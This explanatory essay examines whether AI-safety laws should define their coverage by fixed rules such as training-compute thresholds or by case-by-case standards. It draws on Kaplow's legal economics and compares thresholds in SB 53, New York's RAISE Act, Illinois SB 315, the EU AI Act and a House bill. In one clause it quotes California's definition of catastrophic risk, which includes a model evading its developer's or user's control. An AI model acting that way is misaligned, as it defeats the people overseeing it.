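# Rules versus standards in designing triggers for AI regulation

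## What is a regulatory trigger, and how does a rule differ from a standard?

A regulatory trigger is the test in a law that determines whether the law applies to a particular AI model or developer. Laws aimed at catastrophic harm from AI need a trigger because their duties (written safety frameworks, audits, incident reports) are expensive, and few people want to apply them to every spam filter and photo editor.

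Lawmakers must choose the test before anyone knows for certain which models are dangerous. Most of the models a statute will govern do not exist when it passes, and developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes that a test that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses risky ones.

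Lawmakers can write a statute as a rule, which applies to any model with a specified feature that is visible early and tends to go with danger. Or they can write it as a standard, which applies to any dangerous model and leaves an official or a court to judge each one when it appears. Legal scholars have debated rules versus standards for decades, mostly in relation to pollution, accidents and tax.

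### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour." The driver, the police officer and the judge can all apply it by looking at a number. A standard is a command whose content someone settles case by case, usually after the event, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed." The driver has to guess what a court will later call reasonable, and the court has to decide from the road, the weather and the traffic.

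These definitions follow Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who works on the economics of law. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) found that writers used the two words loosely and conflated separate issues, so he distinguished them by timing alone. His example is closer to AI than speed limits are. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide after a spill whether the substance was hazardous.

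Rules and standards differ by degree. A statute that lists some hazardous chemicals, or gives judges criteria for identifying them, is more rule-like than one that only uses the word "hazardous." For Kaplow, the wording matters less than how much people can know in advance about how the law will apply. If everyone expects the judge to follow a recent government study of toxic chemicals, the word "hazardous" works almost like a list. Precedent has a similar effect, because once a court has ruled on one substance, that part of the standard becomes a rule for everyone else.

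In AI policy, the word "standard" often has a second meaning, a technical norm agreed by experts, as in "international standards" for testing. The same statutes contain both kinds of standard.

Kaplow's before-and-after contrast also needs care when applied to a trigger. In a speeding case, the conduct is over by the time the court rules. A model can keep running after an official decides that the law covers it, and that decision may well come before anyone has suffered harm. Kaplow notes that the contrast is somewhat weaker for licences and other decisions about future conduct. But with a trigger, the act that matters is mostly training the model, and a developer can know whether the law will cover its model before committing the money under a rule, but may find out only afterwards under a standard.

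### Why a rule both misses and overreaches

A rule needs a feature that people can observe, and that feature is rarely the thing the lawmaker cares about. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) bases its account of rules on this gap, and defines a rule as a generalisation that people treat as binding. For example, a restaurant owner who wants a quiet room bans dogs, because dogs often bark and beg. The ban is overinclusive because it covers cases its purpose would leave alone, such as a sleeping guide dog, and underinclusive because it misses cases its purpose would cover, such as a customer with a loud radio. The ban still applies to the guide dog, because if the owner waived it whenever it didn't serve its purpose, it would be advice rather than a rule.

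Overinclusive cases are false alarms, and underinclusive cases are misses. The 55 mph limit produces a false alarm when a careful driver does 60 on an empty road at noon, and a miss when somebody does 50 in thick fog. Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. No speed limit can eliminate both, because speed is only a measurable proxy for danger.

California's law on advanced AI has the same gap between its aim and its trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is aimed at "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a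 cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The trigger, however, depends only on whether training used more than 10²⁶ operations. It therefore misses a model below that figure that could help someone make a pathogen, and gives a false alarm for a model above it that has no such dangerous capabilities.

The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. They left these models out for now to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model, meaning one above the compute line, so a small model that helped somebody build a weapon would not pose a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense. The statute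 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

Standards are attractive because an official applying one could ask directly whether a model poses serious risk, and so exempt a large but harmless model and cover a small but dangerous one. But officials work with limited time and evidence, so they might judge the risk wrongly.

### Early or late, simple or complex

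When a law gets its content is a separate question from how many distinctions that content draws. Assuming that rules are crude and standards are subtle confuses the two. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates these questions and uses the separation to clarify the common complaint that rules are over- and underinclusive.

All four combinations are possible. For speeding, a single limit for every road is early and simple, while a schedule of limits by road type, vehicle weight and weather is early and complex. A court that asked only whether the driver was going faster than the surrounding traffic would be applying a late and simple test. If it heard experts on braking distance, visibility and tyre wear, the test would be late and complex.

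In practice, rules can be more precise than standards. Kaplow points out that tax codes and safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax a person ought to pay. And in a routine negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions extensive expert studies. The belief that standards are more precise depends on adjudicators having almost unlimited resources.

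Much of the case against rules therefore applies only to simple rules, and lawmakers can answer it by adding detail. But they can add only the distinctions they foresee. A list that experts drew up in 2025 cannot include a hazard that nobody had thought of by then. Standards have an advantage here because their content is settled later, when they are applied. That advantage is probably larger in AI than in road traffic, because surprises are common in AI.

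California's statute requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that make up the trigger. The department must consider separately whether people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them, and how complex that determination is. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer, which may be difficult even when the determination is simple and can be made early. For example, a private company's revenue is a single number known early, but outsiders can't easily check it.

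### How to estimate training compute

Nearly every AI trigger now in law uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Chip makers quote FLOP *per second*, which is a speed. Training compute is a total.)

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. That gives the usual estimate:

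training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model's training compute is 63 per cent of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. It would exceed the European threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

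The formula is approximate and omits some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, it should count only the parameters in use. The formula also covers only the original training run, whereas California's figure includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company near the threshold needs to add the computation for those too.

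A developer can also calculate the same number from its hardware. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines includes both an "architecture-based" approach, the family to which the formula belongs, and a "hardware-based" one, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the speed the chips actually achieve. For example, 2,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about three months to reach 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer has to plan the chips, months, parameters and tokens before the run begins, so it can know early and fairly reliably whether it will cross a threshold. But it cannot infer from any of these quantities what the finished model will be able to do.

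### The three candidates

A compute threshold is a rule that covers models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. A capability evaluation here means a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. Designation is a regulator's decision that a particular model or firm falls under the law.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, contains all three. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if evaluation with appropriate technical tools shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it gives the developer a procedure for arguing otherwise.

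The compute threshold is a rule. Designation is closer to a standard, though published criteria make it somewhat more like a rule. A capability evaluation could be either. It would be a complex rule if the statute named the test and the pass mark, but Article 51 requires only "appropriate" tools, including benchmarks, which leaves most of the content to be decided later.

### The thresholds in law and in draft

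American lawmakers have mostly copied the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the federal government. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market exceeded that threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order.

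California adopted the number in September 2025. New York followed with the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier model nearly word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit.

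Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June 2026. A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grew out of it and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The European Union also has a lower number. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as the guideline for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose" in the first place.

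| Law or draft | Training compute (FLOP) | Who it covers | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act, Article 51 | over 10²⁵ | General-purpose models, presumed to have high-impact capabilities | None |
| European Commission, guideline (not binding) | over 10²³ | Models that generate language, or images or video from text, treated as general-purpose | None |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | Developers of foundation models | "Large" developer: over $500 million a year |
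| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended (in effect 1 January 2027) | over 10²⁶ | As California, with an exemption for university research | As California |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 (in effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028) | over 10²⁶ | As California | As California |
| U.S. House of Representatives, Great American AI Act (draft) | over 10²⁶ | Developers of foundation models with revenue over $50 million a year | "Large": over $500 million a year |
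| U.S. House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act (bill) | over 10²⁶ | Developers of foundation models | Over 36 months, "large": over $50 million, plus at least $1 billion of AI spending; "very large": over $5 billion, plus at least $10 billion |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | over 10²⁶; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers, who had to report to the government | None |

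In the three state laws, compute determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue determines how many duties it has. A California company with a model over the compute threshold and little revenue must still publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only a "large" developer must write and follow a safety framework. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a company with $50 million of revenue or less would not be a frontier developer at all, whatever models it had trained, although the Center for Data Innovation treats the draft as matching the state laws. The FRONTIER Act drops that revenue minimum but still requires both revenue and spending for the "large" category, so a laboratory that had spent billions and sold almost nothing would not count as "large".

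Each current compute threshold is also paired with a standard. The American texts apply only to a "foundation model", defined as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They don't define "broad" or "wide" numerically. A model built for one domain can therefore fall outside these laws however much compute was used to train it.

The European Union's term "general-purpose" is similarly vague, and the 10²³ guideline is an attempt to make that standard more predictable. The Commission chose the figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model of about one billion parameters on a large data set, which by the formula above means around 17 trillion tokens. A model that exceeds the figure may still be too narrow to qualify, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives transcription,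 weather forecasting and gaming as examples. The guideline also recognises that a model trained with less compute may qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

New York's first version covered smaller models than any of the American texts in the table. According to JD Supra, the December 2025 act also applied to models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to get similar abilities at lower cost, if the compute had cost more than $5 million. The March amendments removed that clause, so none of the American definitions now covers a small model on the basis that it was distilled from a larger one.

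Lawmakers can revise a rule, and Kaplow does not consider the prospect of revision a strong argument against having one. But they have given officials very different powers to make revisions. The European Commission must amend its thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would have to aim for the threshold that best separates developers and models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. However, the bill would let the official only raise the threshold. If efficiency gains made smaller models hazardous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

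## When is it cheaper to fix the test in advance?

Deciding what a law covers takes work. Someone has to study the hazard, developers have to find out whether the law applies to them, and officials or courts have to settle doubtful cases. Economists compare rules and standards by adding up the cost of this work, along with the harm that people cause or avoid because of what they expect the law to require.

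Ehrlich and Posner (1974) made an early version of this comparison in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, and Colin Diver applied it to government agencies in *Optimal Administrative Precision* (1983). Diver judged a rule by three criteria: transparency (its words mean the same thing to everybody), accessibility (people can apply it to a concrete case without much effort), and congruence (following it produces the behaviour the regulator wanted). A compute threshold is transparent and accessible but much less congruent.

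Improving congruence usually means adding detail, which costs money. But lawmakers shouldn't simply minimise that cost, because the simplest rules, as Kaplow points out, might permit everything or set the same speed limit on all roads. Detail is worthwhile when some acts are much more harmful than others and people can easily find out how harmful their own acts are. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of rules about the routes on which drivers may carry hazardous substances. Most drivers ignore the rules because they never carry any. The few who carry them regularly are the ones whose behaviour matters, and they study the rules closely.

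A detailed AI rule could work the same way. If a statute set special terms for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, a company building a shopping assistant would need to read only one line of it. Detail is less worthwhile when the government has to establish the facts. A firm can decide that the information isn't worth getting, but officials have to investigate the distinction in every case, even when it didn't affect what anyone did.

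### Paying once or paying every time

In 1992 Kaplow applied this accounting to the choice between rules and standards. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers must do the research first, for example to list which chemicals are hazardous. A standard postpones that research, so each firm has to predict what a court will decide, and each court has to do the research itself.

A simplified version of the comparison needs five quantities:

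cost of a rule = R + n × r

cost of a standard = S + n × s

R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and n is the number of determinations, meaning occasions on which somebody has to work out whether the law applies. The cost of each determination is r under the rule and s under the standard, including what both the developer and the official spend. Normally R is larger than S, and s is larger than r. The rule is cheaper when

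n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million per determination, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $1.5 million per determination. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $1.4 million per determination, so it becomes cheaper at about 13 determinations.

| Determinations | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
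|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.5 million | $9.5 million |
| 13 | $21.3 million | $21.5 million |
| 100 | $30 million | $152 million |

The formula leaves out the harm from misses and false alarms, which belongs in the total, and an effect on behaviour that Kaplow counts in favour of rules. When people can learn the law easily, fewer give up harmless activities out of fear, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones wrongly expecting to escape a penalty. This can be true even if courts would draw finer distinctions under a standard, because distinctions that nobody can predict don't influence what people do.

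The number of court cases is a poor guide to n, since a clear rule may lead many people to comply without ever seeing a judge. In Kaplow's example, many small businesses dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. They are unlikely to be able to work out the environmental effects themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to try, so it is better to specify the permitted methods in advance. If hardly anyone uses a substance, the research might never be needed. The cases also have to be alike. Negligence disputes are common, but many involve circumstances that nobody would have thought to write a rule about.

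AI has both kinds of population. A handful of companies train the largest models. If together they produced eight a year, the invented standard would cost $14 million in its first year and the rule would cost $20.8 million. The rule would become cheaper during the second year if nobody had to rewrite it.

Small models are far more numerous, because universities, companies and hobbyists all adapt published models for their own purposes. At $1.5 million each, ten thousand determinations would cost $15 billion. Developers wouldn't pay that, so they would guess instead and make mistakes. Under a compute threshold, most of them could answer the question in seconds, because their training runs fall far below it.

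It is harder to say whether ten thousand small models are one situation repeated ten thousand times. Many are minor variations on a few published models, and their number favours a rule, which could deal with them as a group. The few hazardous ones are more likely to be oddities, such as a small model trained on unusual biological data, and standards work best for oddities.

### When the rule goes out of date

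The break-even calculation assumes that lawmakers write the rule once. If they had to rewrite it from scratch every year, at $20 million each time, writing the rule would cost $100 million over five years, while writing the standard would still cost only $2 million. The break-even point would rise from 13 determinations to 70, or 14 a year. With only eight frontier models a year, the rule would always cost more than the standard.

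Rewriting from scratch is the extreme case. If the law has to last T years and each yearly revision costs v, the break-even number is

n = (R + (T − 1) × v − S) / (s − r)

If each revision cost $4 million, perhaps because the researchers already had their methods and data, the five-year break-even point would fall to about 24 determinations, or five a year. The rule would then be cheaper for eight frontier models a year. The cheaper choice therefore depends heavily on whether a revision means changing a number, such as moving a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, or finding something new to measure. Lawmakers would need a new measure if compute stopped being a useful sign of danger.

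In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, the legal scholar Russell Korobkin (2000) calls this problem "chronological heterogeneity", meaning that the right answer for identical facts changes over time. A safety device may be too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers who leave it out will then become wrong, whereas a standard that requires every cost-justified precaution will still be right. The equivalent in AI is a training method that lets a developer get the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute.

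But fast change is also expensive under a standard. Kaplow notes that people find the law harder to predict when it changes implicitly, from one decision to the next. He also cites William Landes and Richard Posner, who compared precedents to a stock of capital that depreciates. If an official's decision about a 2025 model tells developers little about a 2026 model, precedents never accumulate into something like a rule, and s stays high. Kaplow adds that tax and environmental law, which consist largely of detailed rules, do not change more slowly than the way courts apply the negligence standard.

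Kaplow is sceptical of starting with a standard and turning it into a rule once enough cases have come in. Waiting makes sense if information arrives in the meantime, but courts often set precedents knowing little more than was known at the start, and each case supplies only one data point. Commissioning a study may be more efficient. Waiting is probably worth more in AI than in most fields, because new models supply new facts every few months. Even so, a government that tested dozens of models would learn more than one that waited for disputes about two or three.

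Frequent revision also creates the problem of whether to exempt, or "grandfather", models that developers trained under the old rule. Kaplow's analysis of legal change counts against doing so. If there is an even chance that a product will turn out to be dangerous and be banned, investors who expect full compensation will invest too much, because they ignore the chance that the product is worthless to society. An exemption has a similar effect. If a regulator lowers a threshold after discovering that smaller models were hazardous all along, Kaplow's reasoning favours covering existing models too, and perhaps imposing some liability for the past.

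The case is different if circumstances have changed but the model has not. Kaplow's example is a pollutant that harms only a newly introduced strain of crop, so there is no reason to penalise earlier emissions. A model that became hazardous only when someone built a new tool to go with it would be similar. Either way, covering existing models weakens one of the main attractions of a rule, that developers can know their obligations before spending the money.

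### Does an early test have to be crude?

Kaplow claims that rules give wrong results because they are simple, not because lawmakers wrote them in advance. If he is right, adding detail can fix them. For example, if a court would examine ten properties of a chemical before calling it hazardous, lawmakers could write the same ten into a rule.

Korobkin doesn't go as far, because even a complex rule will sometimes overlook a variation that matters.

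Which of them is right depends on whether the facts needed for a finer rule exist yet. For a chemical already in use, they exist or could at least be found. Toxicologists can run the tests before the rule is written instead of waiting for a court to order them, so lawmakers who still choose a crude rule do so to save money. Kaplow has this kind of case in mind, and the claim holds for it.

Nobody can find out in advance exactly what an untrained model will be able to do. No study that a legislature commissioned in 2023 could have established the capabilities of a model trained in 2026. In the formula, no finite R would be enough for the finer rule, because no amount of money would buy the information. The errors of a compute threshold therefore come partly from timing, since a test that applies before training can use only what people can know by then.

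A standard benefits from the delay only if the missing facts become available. An official who examines a finished model can do better than the threshold if tests can reveal what the model can do. Without such tests, the official will fall back on whatever is easy to observe, quite possibly the amount of compute, and the standard will be as crude as the rule and more expensive.

The information also arrives too late to influence the decision to train, but a standard can still affect later decisions, such as whether to release the model and how well to guard it against theft.

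### Developers who never look up the law

The value of a rule depends on whether someone reads it. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) sets out how Kaplow's model treats people who inform themselves about the law and people who don't (Ehrlich's co-author was Richard Posner, not Eric).

If nobody looks up the law, people behave the same way under a rule as under a standard, so the legislature only has to compare the one-off cost of writing a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. With few accidents, a standard is cheaper. If everybody takes legal advice under both, the legislature must also count the cost of that advice. If people will look up a rule, which takes a lawyer a few minutes, but won't pay for a prediction about a standard, a rule also leads them to take better precautions. In practice a population will contain people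 of all three kinds, and the choice depends on the proportions.

All three types probably exist among AI developers. A frontier company employs lawyers who will study the law whether it is a rule or a standard. A start-up may know that a statute applies from 10²⁶ operations but is unlikely to commission a legal opinion on whether its model "poses serious risk". Some hobbyists will not know the law in either form, so its form will matter to them only if an official finds them.

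When the potential harm is catastrophic, the middle group could determine whether a rule is cheaper than a standard. Suppose a clear rule led a few start-ups to take precautions that reduced the chance of a billion-dollar accident by two percentage points. That would save $20 million on average, the whole cost of writing the rule in the invented example. But the rule has this effect only on developers it covers, because a start-up that reads the statute and finds its model below the threshold learns that it doesn't have to do anything.

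Posner also doubts that a legislature can use the model at all. To choose between a rule and a standard, it needs to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, and the chance of an accident with and without knowledge of the law, among other things. Holding hearings to collect those figures also has a cost, so the legislature should first work out whether the hearings are worthwhile, which would require another inquiry, and so on without end. And if the hearings did produce all the figures, the legislature would also know enough to write the rule, so it would never have a reason to choose a standard.

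The second part of this objection is weaker for AI than for speeding. A legislature can know that models are changing fast and that there are many small ones without knowing which are dangerous. Those facts can help it choose between a rule and a standard, but they aren't enough to determine the law's content.

Posner's claim that legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws has held up better. American lawmakers did this with the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Copying makes R very small, which may largely explain why the rule is popular, but it doesn't make the number right.

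### What a regulator can learn by waiting

Kaplow's model assumes that everyone knows, or could find out, what it costs a firm to comply. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops this assumption. Its main example is how much capital a bank must hold, but the model applies to any precaution that benefits other people.

Each firm either takes the precaution or doesn't. The precaution is worth 0.5 to society. It costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, and only the firm itself knows its cost. The regulator would like only the low-cost firms to take the precaution, but it must set one requirement for all firms. It treats every possible proportion of low-cost firms, from none to all, as equally likely.

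Under a rule, the regulator has to decide immediately. The precaution costs 0.55 on average and yields a benefit of 0.5, so the best rule doesn't require it and therefore has no effect.

Under a standard, the firms act first. Low-cost firms take the precaution, high-cost firms don't, and the regulator counts how many have taken it. If more than 55 per cent have, the regulator requires the rest to take it too. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the low-cost firms drop the precaution. Changing course costs a firm 0.05 each time. After subtracting those costs, Kotowski and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.076 under the standard, against zero under the rule. The gain fell to 0.046 when they assumed the proportion of low-cost firms was more likely to be middling than extreme, because a regulator that is less uncertain at the outset gains less from watching.

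The advantage depends on two things. The first is that changing course must be cheap. In the version with many firms, once the cost of adjustment exceeds a low-cost firm's cost of complying, the two types no longer behave differently, the regulator learns nothing from watching them, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard. The other is that no firm should be large enough to influence the outcome. A single large firm has a reason to do as little as possible, so as to look like a high-cost firm. If later changes are very expensive, the regulator may let it off, since forcing it to adjust would now do more harm than good. A rule avoids this because the regulator commits itself first. (Size doesn't always favour a rule, though. With intermediate adjustment costs, a standard can still do better even when there is only one firm.)

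This model covers how much care to require, while a trigger decides who has to take care, so the results apply only roughly to triggers. Frontier AI looks more like the case with a few large firms, each of which could gain by making safety measures appear expensive. Small developers are too numerous for any one to influence a regulator, but they are also the hardest to monitor.

How hard it is to comply late depends on what the law requires. A company that learns after training that the law covers its model can still write a safety framework or hire an auditor for little more than it would have paid earlier. But if the law requires removing hazardous material from the training data, the company has to train the model again. If it has already published the model's weights (the parameters anyone needs to run it), nobody can recall all the copies. A late decision about coverage may therefore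 be good enough for a law that requires paperwork, but too late for one that requires precautions during training.

The regulator in the model also knows exactly how much good the precaution does. Kotowski and colleagues concede that this may be "a formidable requirement" even for bank capital. It is plainly harder to meet for AI catastrophes, which have no track record to measure.

### Self-serving developers and hindsight

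Korobkin added to this analysis by asking what happens when people make predictable mistakes. Economists had suggested that vague laws mostly make people too cautious, since anyone who dislikes risk will stay well clear of a line they can't see. Psychologists have found a bias in the other direction. In one set of experiments, people who read the same account of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been asked to play. Drivers with this bias will consider their own speed reasonable. A developer that has spent a year making its model safe will probably conclude that a law about models that pose serious risk doesn't apply to it.

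Hindsight can also bias judges and officials. People who know that an event happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and even experienced decision makers have trouble correcting for this. A court that applies a standard after an accident may therefore fault precautions that were sensible at the time. This would matter a great deal if a court had to decide, after an attack, whether the developer should have realised that its model was dangerous enough to be covered, but it matters less if an official decides on coverage before anything has gone wrong.

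Rules also have undesirable effects on behaviour. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. A selfish neighbour will play the stereo at 99 decibels, and a considerate one may conclude from the law that this is acceptable and do the same. Similarly, a compute threshold could lead some developers to train just below it and others to take it as evidence that smaller models are safe.

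Private bargains can correct some of the mistakes in a noise rule. A sleeper can pay the neighbour to turn the music down, and a clear rule makes it obvious who has to pay whom, although people also tend to demand more for a right once they know it's theirs. Nobody can make such a bargain with every developer whose model might help to start an epidemic, so bargaining can't correct the mistakes in an AI rule. Korobkin regards this as a point in favour of standards, if officials can apply them correctly.

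### Harm too large to judge afterwards

Judging people after the event gives them a reason to be careful only if they have something to lose. Kotowski and colleagues mention in a note that liability would fail for banks whose risks endanger the whole economy, because a bank couldn't pay for the harm (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof).

The problem is more severe for small AI developers. If a company worth $5 million has a model that contributes to $1 billion of damage, the threshold for catastrophe in California's statute, a court can take at most $5 million from it, or 0.5% of the damage. A purely self-interested owner would therefore take precautions suited to a far smaller accident. A frontier company could pay more, but not enough to cover the damage from a pandemic, and payment would not undo that damage.

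This is a strong argument for deciding before the harm occurs. An official can apply a standard in advance too, by examining each finished model before its developer may release it, so the argument doesn't favour rules in particular, though people sometimes use it that way. As Kaplow notes of licences, the remaining choice is between deciding a question once for a whole class of cases and deciding it separately in each case. The number of cases matters as much to that choice as before.

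There are few enough frontier models that case-by-case review looks affordable. At the invented price, eight reviews a year would cost $12 million, which is little compared with the harm they might prevent. But nobody could review every small model this way. To find the few hazardous ones, a regulator would need to select models for review by some feature that is cheap to check, preferably one that developers already know and can report themselves. Kaplow observes that self-reporting tends to be efficient when the people reporting can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can. Developers know how much compute they used and what data they trained on, but they may not know what the model can do until somebody pays to test it.

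## Where should the line go if every line makes mistakes?

A trigger is what statisticians call a classifier, like a spam filter or a screening test for cancer. Since every cut-off makes some errors, a lawmaker can compare what they would cost at each one and choose the cheapest:

expected loss = (cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms)

*Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) applies the same formula to software that flags possible money laundering.

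If a miss did as much harm as a false alarm, the best trigger would be the one with the fewest errors. When one does more harm than the other, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a wrong refusal annoys a customer, while approving a fraud loses the bank the whole amount.

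### When is one more model worth covering?

Covering a harmless model wastes the cost of coverage, c. Missing a hazardous model allows harm that oversight would have prevented, though it also saves c. If a hazardous model does harm H on average, and oversight prevents a share s of that harm, a miss costs s × H − c. (H is an average, so it already allows for hazardous models that nobody ever misuses.) For a model with a probability p of being hazardous, coverage is the better bet when

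p × (s × H − c) > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides leaves a simpler condition:

p × H × s > c

Covering a model is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that the model is hazardous, times the harm a hazardous model would do, times the share of that harm that oversight prevents. Suppose one model in 200 of some type is hazardous, a hazardous one does $1 billion of harm on average, and oversight prevents a fifth of it. Covering a model of that type is then worthwhile if it costs less than $1 million.

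In this example, 199 of every 200 covered models are false alarms, but the trigger may still be a good one. *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow's 2012 article on how much evidence the law should demand, reaches the same conclusion about licences and other decisions on future conduct. Even a very low likelihood of harm can justify a prohibition if the harm would be great. An examiner should require stronger evidence before licensing someone to drive lorries full of hazardous chemicals than before issuing an ordinary licence. Similarly, doctors may give a cheap, safe vitamin to patients who probably don't need it.

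If a law requires only a document that nobody reads, the share s is close to zero, and no model is worth covering, however dangerous.

### Lowering the line from 10²⁵ to 10²³

Suppose a legislature is considering lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ operations, which would cover 3 more hazardous models and 500 more harmless ones. These model counts are invented, but the change would certainly cover many more models, since more than 200 had already passed 10²³ when Pistillo and colleagues wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

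If coverage means a $0.5 million test, the 500 false alarms cost $250 million, or about $83 million for each hazardous model caught. If it means $10 million of audits, security and paperwork, the false alarms cost $5 billion, or about $1.7 billion for each hazardous model caught. The models and errors are the same in both cases, so nobody can judge whether 10²³ is too low without knowing what the rule requires once a model crosses it.

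This favours light duties at a low line and heavier ones at a higher line. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 American proposal that would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) would use compute mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. It would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

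The first two thresholds in force did the reverse. The European Union's line was ten times lower than the one in President Biden's executive order, yet it carried more extensive duties, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Heavier duties may also prevent more harm, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But they have to prevent enough extra harm to justify their extra cost at the lower line, where hazardous models are probably rarer.

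The cost per catch can also vary widely around the $83 million average. Suppose moving the line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would bring in 2 of the hazardous models and 80 harmless ones, and moving it on to 10²³ would bring in the last hazardous model and the other 420 harmless ones. With the $0.5 million test, the first move costs $20 million per catch and the second $210 million. If each catch prevents $100 million of harm, lowering the line all the way to 10²³ looks worthwhile on average, but the legislature would do better to stop at 10²⁴. In general, as Kaplow points out, a threshold is in the right place when the benefit and the cost of moving it slightly are equal. The choice therefore depends on the models close to the line, not on the far more dangerous ones well above it, which every option covers.

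### Why one number fails for two kinds of model

Raising a compute threshold exempts more harmless models but also more hazardous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. A speed limit involves the same trade-off. How bad the trade-off is depends on how well compute separates hazardous models from harmless ones, which varies by kind of model. More compute tends to improve all of a general-purpose model's abilities, including dangerous ones. For specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins, Heim and Koessler doubt that the relationship is strong enough for a compute threshold to work well. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and they need roughly a hundredth of the compute.

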